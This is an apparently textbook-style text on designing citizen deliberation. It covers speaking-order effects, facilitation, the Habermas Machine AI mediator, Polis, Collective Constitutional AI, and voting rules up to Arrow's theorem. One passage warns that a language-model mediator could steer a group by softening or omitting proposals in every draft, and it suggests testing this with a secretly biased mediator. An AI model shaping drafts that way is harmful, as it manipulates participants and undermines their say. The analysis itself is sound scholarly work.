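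In a large field experiment, participants' views shifted with the political leanings of the people at their table. On 26 June 2010 the organisation AmericaSpeaks held town hall meetings about the federal budget deficit in 19 American cities. Nearly 3,000 people took part, at tables of about ten, and the organisers assigned seats at random within each city. Researchers surveyed participants before and after the day about six proposals, such as cutting defence or taxing the rich. Liberals, moderates and conservatives all moved in a conservative direction at more conservative tables and in a liberal direction at more liberal ones. Contrary to what group polarisation would predict, neither liberals nor conservatives became especially extreme when seated with like-minded people. Similar meetings about health care in California in 2007 showed the same pattern.

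People at the same table also shifted together on particular proposals in ways that ideology didn't explain. Among people who found the discussion informative, liberals tended to become more supportive of spending cuts and conservatives of taxing the rich. This suggests that people listened to reasons, though it relies on their own judgement of how informative the discussion was. Random seating also affected what people thought at the end of the day, which is awkward for a convener. Moving people to new tables between sessions would reduce the influence of any one table.

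### Changes that averages miss

In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should also check whether participants change places in the range of opinion. Suppose three participants rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. After the discussion, they might rate it 4, 5 and 6 respectively, or 6, 5 and 4. The spread of opinion shrinks by the same amount in both cases, but only in the second do the sceptic and the supporter switch sides.

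To measure this, Goyal and colleagues use Kendall's τ (tau), a rank correlation that compares the order of every pair of people before and after. It equals 1 if the order stays the same, as in the first case, and −1 if it reverses completely, as in the second. DeGroot's model never reverses the order of any two people if the weights are equal or if everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards the average.

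An analysis of two of Meta's Community Forums, the 2022 forum on the metaverse (a shared virtual world) and the 2023 forum on generative AI, compared participants with control groups that answered the same questions twice without taking part. Participants changed places more than the control group did on 97 per cent of the questions in 2022 and 93 per cent in 2023. Opinions in the control groups consistently moved closer together without any discussion, while participants' opinions moved closer on some issues and further apart on others. The control groups received no briefing materials, so the comparison shows the effect of the whole event, not of the conversation alone.

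The control groups also cast some doubt on the slight homogenisation that Luskin and colleagues found. They compared opinions before and after discussion without a control group, so some of that effect may come from answering the same survey twice.

Goyal and colleagues then used a language model to rate 6,232 statements from a 2021 event with 617 people in 116 groups. A group tended to move towards whichever side its members supported aloud, and the link was stronger when they justified their positions well. New content in a statement made no comparable difference. Participants who had not spoken on a topic moved in the same direction, though a little less. These are correlations, and a group already changing its mind might also have spoken more favourably. But if opinion does follow what people say aloud, a side whose supporters rarely speak is at a disadvantage even when its arguments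 are good.

### Why early speakers have an advantage

Speaking order can matter even when everyone speaks for the same time and gives all views equal weight. In *Anchoring in Deliberations* (2020), the philosophers Stephan Hartmann and Soroush Rafiee Rad modelled a group of rational people who want only to find the truth, and found that the first speaker still had an outsized influence.

A simpler model shows one way this can happen. Ana, Ben and Cleo speak in that order, and after each speech the two listeners move a third of the way towards the view they have just heard. When Ben speaks, his view is already one-third Ana's, so Cleo, who has heard Ana directly, hears part of Ana's view again. She could correct for this only if she knew how much of Ben's opinion had come from Ana. After one round, the group's average opinion is 43 per cent Ana's original view, 32 per cent Ben's and 25 per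 cent Cleo's. If they keep speaking in the same order until they agree, the shares become 47, 32 and 21 per cent.

Sunstein describes a related effect, the cascade, in which people who know little follow those who have already spoken. Suppose panel members must judge whether the river plot will flood again. Each has private evidence that points the right way two times out of three, but they announce only their conclusions. If the first two say it won't flood, a third member whose evidence says it will has two signals against her one, so she sensibly agrees with them. Everyone after her does the same, and the panel never learns what evidence they had.

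If members follow their own evidence whenever the two sides are balanced, the first two speakers are both wrong with probability 1/9 and both right with probability 4/9. Otherwise they disagree, their views cancel out, and the next two start afresh. A long enough series of speakers therefore settles on the wrong answer one time in five. If 21 people with the same evidence voted privately before anyone spoke, the majority would be wrong only about 6 per cent of the time. Nobody behaved irrationally or tried to deceive the others. They could have avoided the cascade by sharing their evidence before their conclusions.

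### Facilitators, timers and private opinions

The usual remedies deal with different parts of the problem:

| Remedy | What it can equalise | What it leaves unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | Chances to speak, and interruptions | The facilitator's own influence |
| Timed turns | The length of each speech | How often people speak, and who gets attention |
| Random speaking order | The chance of going first | Influence within any single round |
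| Private first opinions | Influence on people's starting positions | Influence once the talking begins |

A facilitator can respond to the discussion as it happens, for example by inviting a quiet member to finish a sentence. AmericaSpeaks trained its moderators to encourage everyone to speak and to keep their own opinions out of it. But Karpowitz and colleagues note that moderators often concentrate on getting different views aired rather than on equal speaking time, and tend not to think about gender at all. Facilitators also decide what counts as off topic, and some members in Snohomish County complained about this. A count of who has spoken, shown to the facilitator at each break, would at least make the imbalance visible.

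The online platform that Stanford uses for its Deliberative Polls replaces the facilitator with software. Participants join a visible queue, and each turn lasts up to 45 seconds. The time limit prevents long speeches, and the queue makes it harder to talk over someone. But the platform doesn't make people join the queue, so total speaking time can still be unequal. In a 25-minute discussion among five people, an equal share would be five minutes each, but someone who takes ten full turns speaks for seven and a half minutes, while someone who takes two speaks for a minute and a half. The council could make total speaking time more equal by giving priority to people who have spoken least.

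Random speaking order gives everyone the same chance of going first. In the simple model with three speakers, this makes expected influence equal, but actual influence in any one discussion is still unequal. Changing the order between rounds helps more. If the second round repeats the order of the first, Ana's share of the average opinion after two rounds is 46 per cent and Cleo's is 22 per cent. If the second round reverses the order, their shares are 41 and 28 per cent.

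Collecting opinions privately can reduce unequal influence before the discussion starts. Members write down what they think, and why, before anyone speaks, and then see all the answers at once without names. If a group of three gives the answers equal weight, each makes up a third of the average. Leaving out names also prevents people from giving the chair's answer extra weight. However, this method favours people who write easily, and some members may feel bound by what they wrote. Asking for reasons before positions, and letting members dictate their answers, would reduce both problems.

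For the river panel, the council could combine these measures at little expense. Members would first write their reasons privately. The facilitator would read them out in random order and then open the discussion, giving priority to those who had spoken least. The final vote would be secret. These measures don't make people listen equally, so Ana could still gain influence by ignoring the others.

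### The Habermas Machine

An AI mediator takes over more of the work. It is a language-model system that drafts or summarises the group's position during a deliberation. The best known is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher and presented in the journal *Science* in 2024. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, who include several of its developers, explain how it works:

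1. **Written opinions.** Each member of a small group writes a short paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and gives reasons.
2. **Candidate statements.** A language model reads all the paragraphs and drafts many possible group statements, for example 32, that combine them in different ways.
3. **Predicted personal rankings.** A second model predicts, from each member's paragraph, how that member would rank the drafts. The developers trained it on rankings by earlier participants.
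4. **A simulated election.** A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects one or a few of the drafts. The members then rank the selected drafts themselves, and the winner becomes the group's first statement.
5. **Critiques.** Each member writes what is wrong with the statement or missing from it.
6. **Revision.** The system drafts new statements from the opinions, the first statement and the critiques, and holds another simulated election. The members rank the results and finally choose between the first winner and the revised one.

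The whole process took about 15 minutes for each question. The system drafted its statements in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes.

The *Science* paper reports experiments with 5,734 participants. People preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. This is a modest lead, and the mediators were ordinary participants given the job, so it doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional. Tessler and colleagues emphasise speed, fairness and scale more than any superhuman skill. When the developers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the quality of the statements.

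The revised statements received more approval than the first ones, and groups were less divided after the process than before. The developers repeated the experiment with a sample chosen to match the British population and again found that groups moved in similar directions on some topics.

### How the machine treats minorities

Tessler and colleagues report that the first statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers. If four members of a group of five want to lower the voting age and one doesn't, the dissenter's view would get about a fifth of the weight. After the critiques, the revised statements gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight. This may be because dissenters probably have more to criticise in a statement that the majority likes.

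Whether this is a fault depends on what the statement is for. Giving the minority extra weight may help a group find wording that everyone can accept. But if the council reads the statement as a measure of support for each option, it will overestimate the minority's support. Reporting a vote on the options alongside the statement would prevent that mistake.

The developers can also deliberately change how the system treats minorities, because the step that combines the rankings is separate from the language models. In an earlier version, they tried several formulas, including one that gave every participant's preferences equal weight and one that considered only the most dissatisfied participant. Tessler and colleagues see this separate step as an advantage, since outsiders can inspect a voting rule much more easily than a language model. The council should choose the rule in advance, as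 it should with voting weights.

### Who controls the mediator

The machine removes some of the inequalities of ordinary discussion by removing the conversation. All opinions enter the system at the same time, so nobody speaks first or interrupts. But participants in the trials didn't question one another, and one member's reason reached the others only if it appeared in a draft. Tessler and colleagues say that managing live discussion and collecting the opinions fall outside the machine's role, so a convener could still add a facilitated conversation.

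The mediator also gains power like a chair's over the agenda. If it writes 32 drafts and the group sees four, members choose among those four without knowing what the other 28 contain. A language model that tends to soften demands or leave out an unusual proposal could do so in every draft, and voting among the drafts would not restore the proposal. Members can object in their critiques, but someone who criticises a draft usually accepts its general shape.

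Another risk is that the predicted rankings may be wrong. The machine uses one paragraph to predict Ana's ranking, which serves as her vote. If she wrote only about her flooded cellar, any prediction of her views on parking is a guess. The predictions may be worse for people who write differently from those in the training data, and these could easily be the people whom ordinary discussions also neglect. Because Ana never sees the ranking, she can't tell whether it was accurate.

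The groups became less divided, but that doesn't show whether the machine steered them. People may have learned from one another's opinions, or the statement's confident wording may have persuaded them. A trial could separate these explanations by giving some groups a mediator secretly biased toward one side and measuring how far their opinions moved that way. The software moderator on Stanford's platform is much less able to steer people because it only manages the queue.

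Tessler and colleagues accept that the opacity of language models could undermine the legitimacy of the results. They want developers to build fairness principles into each part of the system and to monitor it with interpretability tools, which help find out how a model arrives at its output. They also say the field needs more empirical and technical work before public bodies can rely on such systems. In the meantime, a council could publish every draft, including the rejected ones, and let each member correct the ranking predicted for them before the simulated election. It could also let members submit their own drafts, so that the group would not vote only on drafts written by the system.

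## Gathering preferences with limited time and attention

Even after a fair discussion, the council has to find out what the members want, and they have limited time to tell it. Suppose the river panel meets for six hours on a Saturday. The members spend 80 minutes reading a briefing and an hour questioning experts. If each of the 20 then speaks for ten minutes, everyone spends 200 minutes talking or listening, which leaves 20 minutes for the vote. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) call this limited supply an attention budget and suggest that AI could improve how it is used. Reading, speaking and voting all draw on the same budget, so a longer ballot means a shorter briefing or less discussion.

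### What a ballot costs

Ten options make 45 pairs. At ten seconds a pair, a member needs seven and a half minutes to compare them all. Sorting takes less time because some answers follow from others. If Ana prefers the park to the flats and the flats to the car park, nobody needs to ask her to compare the park with the car park. Even an efficient sort needs 22 comparisons in the worst case, because there are 3,628,800 ways to rank ten options and 21 either-or answers can distinguish only 2,097,152 of them. With 20 options, an efficient sort needs up to 62 comparisons, while comparing all 190 pairs would take more than half an hour.

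| Ballot | Judgements for ten options | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Approval (yes or no to each) | 10 | The order among the approved options, and among the rest |
| Rating (0 to 10 for each) | 10 | Whether one member's 7 means the same as another's |
| Full ranking | Up to 22 | How strong each preference is, and which options are acceptable |
| Every pair | 45 | The same as a ranking, although it does reveal inconsistent answers |
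| Nine pairs chosen at random | 9 | Most of each member's ranking |

These counts don't reflect how hard each judgement is. Saying yes or no is easier than choosing between a 6 and a 7.

A member who approves four of the ten options shows a preference in the 24 of 45 pairs that contain one approved and one unapproved option, but not in the other 21. Asking members to compare random pairs works well only in large groups. If 20 members answer nine pairs each, every pair gets four answers on average, too few to identify a majority confidently. With a thousand residents, each pair would get an average of 200.

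People often don't finish long ballots. *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (2024) notes that incomplete ballots are common in ranked elections. Under rules that eliminate one candidate at a time, many of these ballots stop counting well before the final round because every candidate on them has been eliminated. The river panel could avoid this by approving options and then ranking the four most approved, which takes ten judgements and at most five comparisons. The council would have to announce the cut-off beforehand because the cut-off determines which options are ranked.

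### When participants write the options

The panel may not want to choose from the council's list. If participants can propose their own options, the ballot grows with each proposal. Suppose everyone proposes one option and votes on 40. Each option then gets 40 votes on average, however many people take part. But each person judges 40 per cent of the options when there are 100 participants, and only 4 per cent when there are 1,000.

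According to Grossi's *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026), a platform with too many ideas for people to read can show everyone the same ranked list or show different ideas to different people. A shared list is easier to understand, but ideas near the top get more attention and therefore more chances to win support. Grossi writes that even how to define a ranking that helps deliberation is an open research question. Such a ranking might, for example, move ideas that few people have seen towards the top.

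Polis, an open-source platform that governments in several countries have used, takes the second approach. Participants write short statements, and the software shows each person a selection to mark "agree", "disagree" or "pass". It then uses principal components analysis, a statistical method, to place people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map, and k-means clustering to divide the map into opinion groups. Participants can see where the groups differ and which statements have support in all of them.

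If each participant votes on 40 of 500 statements, 92 per cent of the table of votes is empty. Two people who vote on random selections will have about three statements in common, so the software has little direct evidence of how far they agree. In a Polis discussion of ride-sharing in Taiwan, participants voted on an average of 10.6 of the 197 statements, or about 5 per cent.

Polis also saves attention by leaving out conversation. People don't reply to one another, and their votes don't include reasons. So although Polis can help identify topics for a deliberation or measure its results, it involves little deliberation by itself.

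### What partial votes can guarantee

A list of the most popular statements can leave out a large minority. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a group in which 51 per cent agree with one set of statements and 49 per cent with another. Every statement on the list will come from the first set.

Their minimum standard, justified representation, rules this out. Suppose n people vote and the convener publishes a list of k statements. Whenever at least n/k people agree with the same statement, at least one of them must agree with something on the list. With 1,000 voters and ten statements, this applies to any 100 people who agree with the same statement. The standard is weak because the other 99 may agree with nothing on the list. A stronger version requires more for larger groups. If 400 people agree with the same four statements,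 at least one of them must agree with four or more on the list.

To meet either standard, the convener has to know which statements the same people support. Suppose half the voters agree only with statement 1 and the other half only with statements 2 and 3. All three have 50 per cent support, but a list of two must include statement 1 to represent everybody. If each person votes on at most one of the three, the convener can't tell the statements apart, and a random choice of two will omit statement 1 a third of the time.

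This makes it hard to decide in advance who will vote on what. Halpern and colleagues prove that for some list lengths, the number of voters needed grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. At that rate, doubling the number of statements multiplies the number of voters needed by about 2,000.

One proposed method chooses the questions as the votes come in. Each new voter sees a provisional list and some other statements, and the algorithm swaps one of these into the list when that would improve representation. It measures representation by counting the first statement on the list that a voter agrees with as 1, the second as ½, the third as ⅓ and so on. Adding a statement that a voter agrees with therefore counts for more if they agree with nothing on the list than if they already agree with several statements.

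The number of voters this method needs grows only slightly faster than the number of statements, but it is very large even when there are few statements. By the method's formula, choosing a list of ten from 500 statements, with each voter casting 40 votes, takes about 570 billion voters to give 95 per cent confidence that the list meets the stronger standard. If the guarantee covers only groups twice as large, it still takes about 330 million.

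Those figures allow for the worst possible pattern of opinion, and real data are easier to work with. Halpern and colleagues tested a version that needs fewer votes on 13 Polis datasets, with between 87 and 1,000 voters casting 20 votes each. In 83 per cent of the trials, it produced a list that certainly met the stronger standard. Choosing the most popular statements did so in 62 per cent, even with access to everyone's vote on every statement. However, the original data had missing votes, which the researchers had to predict before they could run the trials.

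### Who sees which statement

*Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (2021) sets a stricter test, which a list passes only if it would be representative however the missing votes turned out. If each voter sees 40 of 500 statements, chosen at random, about 43 per cent of voters will see none of the statements on a list of ten. Almost no list could then pass, because those voters might all agree on a statement the list omits. Showing everyone the provisional list reduces this uncertainty but leaves less attention for the other statements.

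Any rule for choosing which statements to show favours some over others. Suppose a platform stops showing a statement if the first three voters all disagree with it. By chance, it would drop 6.4 per cent of statements with 60 per cent support, or about 32 out of 500. Statements submitted late can also be at a disadvantage. Halpern and colleagues warn that their guarantee doesn't cover statements that arrive too late for enough people to vote on them, and suggest a deadline for submissions.

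Routing statements to particular people can also distort approval rates. If a platform shows a skate park proposal mostly to people who liked similar ideas, the proposal's approval rate will be higher than its actual support in the town. The council could set aside perhaps ten of each person's 40 votes for randomly chosen statements and use only those votes to estimate support.

### Filling the gaps with predictions

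A convener could instead predict the missing votes. Collaborative filtering, the method behind many film recommendations, predicts a person's votes from those of people who voted similarly. A language model can also use what someone has written, as the Habermas Machine does when it predicts personal rankings. Halpern and colleagues think collaborative filtering is unlikely to allow worst-case guarantees like theirs.

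High overall accuracy can hide serious errors about minorities. Suppose 950 of 1,000 residents would agree to a path with steps down to the river, and 50 who have trouble walking would not. A program that predicts "agree" for everybody is right 95 per cent of the time and wrong about all 50. If these 50 vote like their neighbours on everything else, the program cannot identify them from their other votes. A language model might do better if it were told that someone used a wheelchair, but it would then be predicting that person's opinion from a stereotype.

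The council can check for this by hiding some real votes, predicting them and reporting the accuracy for each group. It would be safer still to use predictions only to decide what to ask next, and to count only votes people have cast.

Summaries of written comments carry the same risk. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes an "erasure" score that rises when a summary contains nothing close to an important criticism. Participants could also challenge a sentence that misrepresents them, and those from under-represented groups could make more challenges. The proposal still needs testing, and somebody would have to decide which criticisms are important.

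### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, worked with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project to gather rules for a chatbot from the American public, using Polis. Anthropic already trained its models with Constitutional AI, in which a model compares pairs of answers against a list of principles, the constitution, that Anthropic's employees had compiled. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened when the public supplied the principles instead.

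The organisers recruited 1,002 adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They couldn't match by race because the survey company's tools didn't track it. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because participants in a pilot without this filter were confused and wrote off-topic statements. The filter saved time explaining the subject, but excluded people who knew little about AI and might still be affected by it.

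Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The reported average of 34 votes per person implies about 1,125 voters, so these totals probably date from before the organisers removed invalid participants.

The organisers started the process with 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. They think these starting statements made little difference, because only the first voters were especially likely to see them. But the statements also showed people what a suitable statement looked like, and no comparison group started with different ones.

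Moderation had a larger effect. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything it considered irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275 statements. It rejected a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, on the grounds that the model had no means of doing so. That may have been true, but removing the statement also meant that participants could not vote on whether the company should build that ability.

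The organisers chose among the 275 statements using a score called group-aware consensus. Polis had found two opinion groups, and a statement's score is the estimated share of one group that agrees multiplied by the share of the other. If 90 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other agree, the score is 0.54. The organisers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, equivalent to about 85 per cent agreement in both groups.

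*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right because the smaller group could block a statement that most participants liked. But the score protects only groups that the software detects. If 50 people spread across both groups opposed a statement and everyone else agreed, the statement would still score about 0.90. A minority also couldn't get a rule of its own onto the list, though it could under justified representation.

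The cut-off was also arbitrary because of sampling error. If the votes were spread evenly, each statement had about 49 votes from the smaller group, and chance alone could move that group's agreement rate by ten percentage points either way. The median score was 0.70, close to the cut-off, so a second sample of Americans could well have produced a noticeably different list.

The rule also removed the hardest questions. The groups disagreed about one statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, so the rule excluded both. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to settle conflicts between principles.

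The organisers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to the model. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Merging prevented repeated ideas from getting extra weight, but it also discarded evidence that many people had the same idea. Anthropic says in *Collective Constitutional AI* that it is not sure it struck the right balance.

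### What the public's rules changed

About half the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the random seed. The two models did almost equally well on tests of general knowledge (72.3 per cent for the public's and 72.4 for the company's) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2). The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a particularly large reduction for disability. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. They scored the company's model 22 points higher for harmlessness, a difference Huang and colleagues call only just significant. However,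 their table labels the same row "harmfulness".

The public's model matched Americans' political opinions less well, by two or three points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues say this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, which fits the public's wish for impartiality.

The two models were trained the same way apart from their constitutions, so the constitutions probably caused the differences, although with only one model trained on each, chance could also explain them. The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that this still needed investigation. Anthropic also used the same training prompts for both models, which it calls a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may have been unrelated to those prompts.

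The participants never discussed the rules with one another. Huang and colleagues suggest that deliberation and examples of how a model behaves would give a more considered result. Both would take more of each person's attention.

### What followed

In 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. It replaced the whole document in January 2026. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues credit Anthropic staff, outside reviewers and several Claude models with contributions to the new version, *Claude's Constitution* (2026). The Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports more than a dozen outside reviewers, including a California judge and a Vatican official. Another reviewer, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, said Anthropic had been open that the constitution did not flow from the governed.

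Anthropic has continued to ask for outside views in other ways. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company also surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, of whom 64 per cent feared job losses from AI and 48 per cent put curing diseases among their top three hopes (Anthropic, 2026). The survey reached about 50 times as many people as the Polis exercise, but asking about hopes and fears gives people less say over particular rules.

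*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects that under the new constitution Anthropic still decides, and that such a thorough document makes questions look settled when the public should be debating them. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans to choose three constitutions every two years. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to adopt one of them. Members would get three months of briefing, which is far more time to learn than the Polis participants had. They would choose among finished drafts, which gives considerable agenda power to whoever writes them. Members of the public could submit a draft only with 100,000 signatures.

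### Money, time, language and access

Suppose the town council has £12,000 to pay participants £15 an hour. That buys 800 hours, enough for 40 hours each from 20 people or half an hour each from 1,600. If one resident in 100 uses a wheelchair, a representative group of 1,600 would include about 16 wheelchair users, while a panel of 20 would probably include none. But half an hour is too little time for participants to learn why the cellars flood.

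Online platforms make it easier to reach large numbers of people. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026), a German foundation, examined 50 uses of AI in citizen participation across 22 countries. It reports that more than 18,000 people took part in a Finnish consultation on Polis in 2024, whereas Zaghouani puts the usual size of a Deliberative Poll at 200 to 500. The Finnish figure doesn't show how much time people gave or which Finns stayed away.

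Cutting participants' pay is likely to exclude people on low incomes first. A shorter meeting disadvantages slow readers and people new to the subject. They may still attend and vote, so the attendance list won't show this disadvantage.

Working in one language excludes some residents and leaves others able to follow the discussion but not to argue. An interpreter who waits for each speaker to finish roughly doubles the time a speech takes, so the council has to allow for that in the timetable. Bertelsmann Stiftung lists automated translation among the most widespread uses of AI in participation. It could translate a statement for every voter within seconds, but a fluent speaker should check the ballot, since a mistranslated option changes what people are voting for.

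An online-only process excludes people without a suitable device or a private place to use it, and Bertelsmann Stiftung warns that AI tools can create new forms of digital exclusion. Paper ballots and telephone voting would let some of these people take part, but staff have to enter the answers. In Cambridge, England, an AI tool roughly halved the time needed to analyse written responses to a 2024 consultation. A council that saved a similar amount of time could use it to enter these answers and telephone people who hadn't replied.

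## Choosing the rule that turns preferences into a decision

Once the council has collected the members' preferences, it needs an aggregation rule, and the choice of rule can settle the result. Suppose it enlarges the river panel to 100 members, who rank the same three options as before:

| Members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A (park) | B (flats) | C (car park) |
| 35 | C (car park) | B (flats) | A (park) |
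| 25 | B (flats) | C (car park) | A (park) |

### One set of rankings, three winners

Plurality, the rule used in British parliamentary elections, counts only first choices. The park gets 40 of these, the car park 35 and the flats 25, so the park wins, although 60 members rank it last.

A two-round runoff keeps the two options with the most first choices and puts them to a second vote. The flats drop out. Their 25 supporters prefer the car park to the park, so the car park wins by 60 to 40.

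The Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, uses the whole ranking. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. The flats get 50 points from their own supporters and one from each of the other 75 members, for a total of 125.

Copeland's rule compares the options two at a time and gives each option a point for every rival it beats. The flats beat the park by 60 to 40 and the car park by 65 to 35. The car park beats the park by 60 to 40.

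| Rule | Park | Flats | Car park | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 40 | 25 | 35 | Park |
| Runoff, second round | 40 | out | 60 | Car park |
| Borda | 80 | 125 | 95 | Flats |
| Copeland | 0 | 2 | 1 | Flats |

An option that beats every other by pairwise majority is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet. The flats are the Condorcet winner here, which is a strong argument for choosing them. Sixty members prefer the flats to the park and 65 prefer them to the car park, so a majority could object if the council chose either alternative.

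The argument against the flats is that only a quarter of the members want them most, and rankings don't show how much the rest like their second choice. Suppose the members keep the same rankings but also rate each option from 0 to 10. Supporters of the park and of the car park give their favourite 10, the flats 1 and the remaining option 0. Supporters of the flats give them 10, the car park 9 and the park 0. The car park then has the highest total, 575, followed by the park with 400 and the flats with 325.

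Borda and Copeland can also disagree. If 51 members rank the park (A) first, the flats (B) second and C third, while 49 rank them B, C, A, the park wins under Copeland because it beats each rival head to head. The flats win under Borda, by 149 points to 102, even though a majority puts the park first. The members in that majority probably won't consider the result a fair compromise, though the other 49 may.

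### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could avoid all such trouble. He considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group, and set out what one might reasonably ask of them:

1. The rule works whatever rankings the members hand in.
2. If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
3. There is no dictator, a member whose preferences the group always follows.
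4. The group's order of any two options depends only on how each member orders those two. This condition is called independence.
5. The group's ranking covers all the options and contains no cycles.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions. All four rules in the table violate independence, as small changes to the rankings show.

- **Plurality.** Suppose the 25 supporters of the flats move the car park into first place. They preferred it to the park before and still do, but the car park now leads the park by 60 to 40, where it used to trail.
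- **Runoff.** Suppose eight supporters of the park come to prefer the flats. The park then drops out with 32 first choices, and the flats beat the car park by 65 to 35. The flats overtake the car park although no member has reordered those two.
- **Borda.** Suppose 16 supporters of the car park put the flats first instead. The car park falls from 95 points to 79, behind the park's 80, although every member orders the car park and the park as before.
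- **Copeland.** In the cycle of Ana, Ben and Cleo, every option beats one rival, so all three tie. If Ben moves the car park to last place, he still prefers the flats to the park, but the park now beats both rivals and pulls ahead of the flats.

Pairwise majority voting without Copeland's points keeps independence and gives up the fifth condition, which is why it can produce a cycle.

Arrow's theorem shows that every rule for combining rankings breaks some condition for some set of rankings, but not how often such rankings occur. It covers only rankings, and adding up ratings instead avoids the problem if members use the scale in the same way. The theorem is therefore narrower than the political scientist William Riker's 1982 argument that results like Arrow's undermine the meaning of democratic decisions.

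The theorem also does not make all rules equally bad. Lorenz and Neumann (2018), in *Opinion Dynamics and Collective Decisions*, describe a related "democratic trilemma" that separates the rules more clearly. A rule can have only two of three properties: it accepts any rankings, it never chooses an option when a majority prefers another, and its group rankings are consistent. In the example with 100 members, plurality and the runoff override a majority when they could have avoided it by choosing the flats. Borda also overrides a majority in the example with 51 and 49 members. Copeland overrides a majority only when there is a cycle and every possible choice would override one.

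The remaining option is to give up the first property and hope that the members' rankings fall into a pattern that rules out cycles.

### Single-peaked preferences

The Scottish economist Duncan Black described such a pattern in 1948. A member's preferences are single-peaked along a line of options if she has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction. The 100 members' preferences are single-peaked if the line runs from the least paving to the most, with the park first, then the flats with gardens, then the car park. Members who want no paving and members who want as much parking as possible favour opposite ends of the line, but both put the flats second.

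With three options and no ties, preferences are single-peaked if nobody ranks at least one of the options last. That option goes in the middle. Ana, Ben and Cleo's cycle fails this test because each option is somebody's last choice.

Black proved that single-peaked preferences produce a majority winner. Suppose 21 members stand in order of their favourite options, from left to right, and consider the eleventh, the median member. The ten members to her right have favourites at or beyond hers, so compared with any option to the left of her favourite, hers is closer to theirs, and they prefer it. With her own vote, her favourite gets at least 11 of the 21 votes. The same reasoning works for any option to the right, so her favourite beats every other option.

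A group with an even number of members has two in the middle, and if their favourites differ, those options can tie. Among the 100 members, the 50th and 51st both favour the flats, so there is no tie. The median member's favourite can therefore win every pairwise vote even when it has the fewest first choices.

The philosopher Christian List points out that unanimity about what to do would remove the problems found by Condorcet and Arrow, but is not necessary. He uses the term meta-agreement for a weaker kind of agreement, on what the disagreement is about. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) explains how a group choosing sources of electricity might reach it. The members first see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment. They then learn that coal is cheap and dirty, gas is cleaner and more expensive,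 and wind is cleaner and more expensive still. Finally, each member picks a favourite and ranks the others by their distance from it.

### Does discussion produce the pattern?

List and colleagues tested this with nine Deliberative Polls, in which participants ranked three to five options on 13 issues before and after the event. Most of the issues concerned electricity in Texas. The others were the Australian head of state, the British monarchy, and an airport and tax-revenue sharing in New Haven, Connecticut.

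They measured how close each set of rankings came to the pattern by calculating the share of participants in the largest group whose preferences were single-peaked along the same line. Ana, Ben and Cleo score two-thirds because one line can fit any two of them but not all three. Without ties, two-thirds is the lowest possible score for three options, and one-third is the lowest for four.

| Public attention to the issue beforehand | Issues | Average score before | Average change |
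|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 0.486 | +0.141 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.308 | +0.116 |
| High | 3 | 0.751 | −0.006 |

The score rose by an average of 0.101 across all 13 issues. It rose most on revenue sharing in New Haven, from 0.515 to 0.803, or from 68 of the 132 participants to 106. The four options there had an obvious order, from full local control to compulsory sharing. Half the New Haven groups discussed revenue sharing first, and half discussed the airport first. In both halves, most or all of the rise in the revenue-sharing score came while the groups were discussing revenue sharing. This is good evidence that the event, rather than something participants read at home, caused the rise.

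Participants became more divided over their first choices on nine of the 13 issues, so they were not simply coming to agree. Knowledge seems to have mattered more. On the ten issues with usable knowledge questions, the score rose by 0.147 among those who knew most at the end and by 0.052 among the rest. On the three prominent issues, it rose by 0.081 among the better informed and fell by 0.106 among the others.

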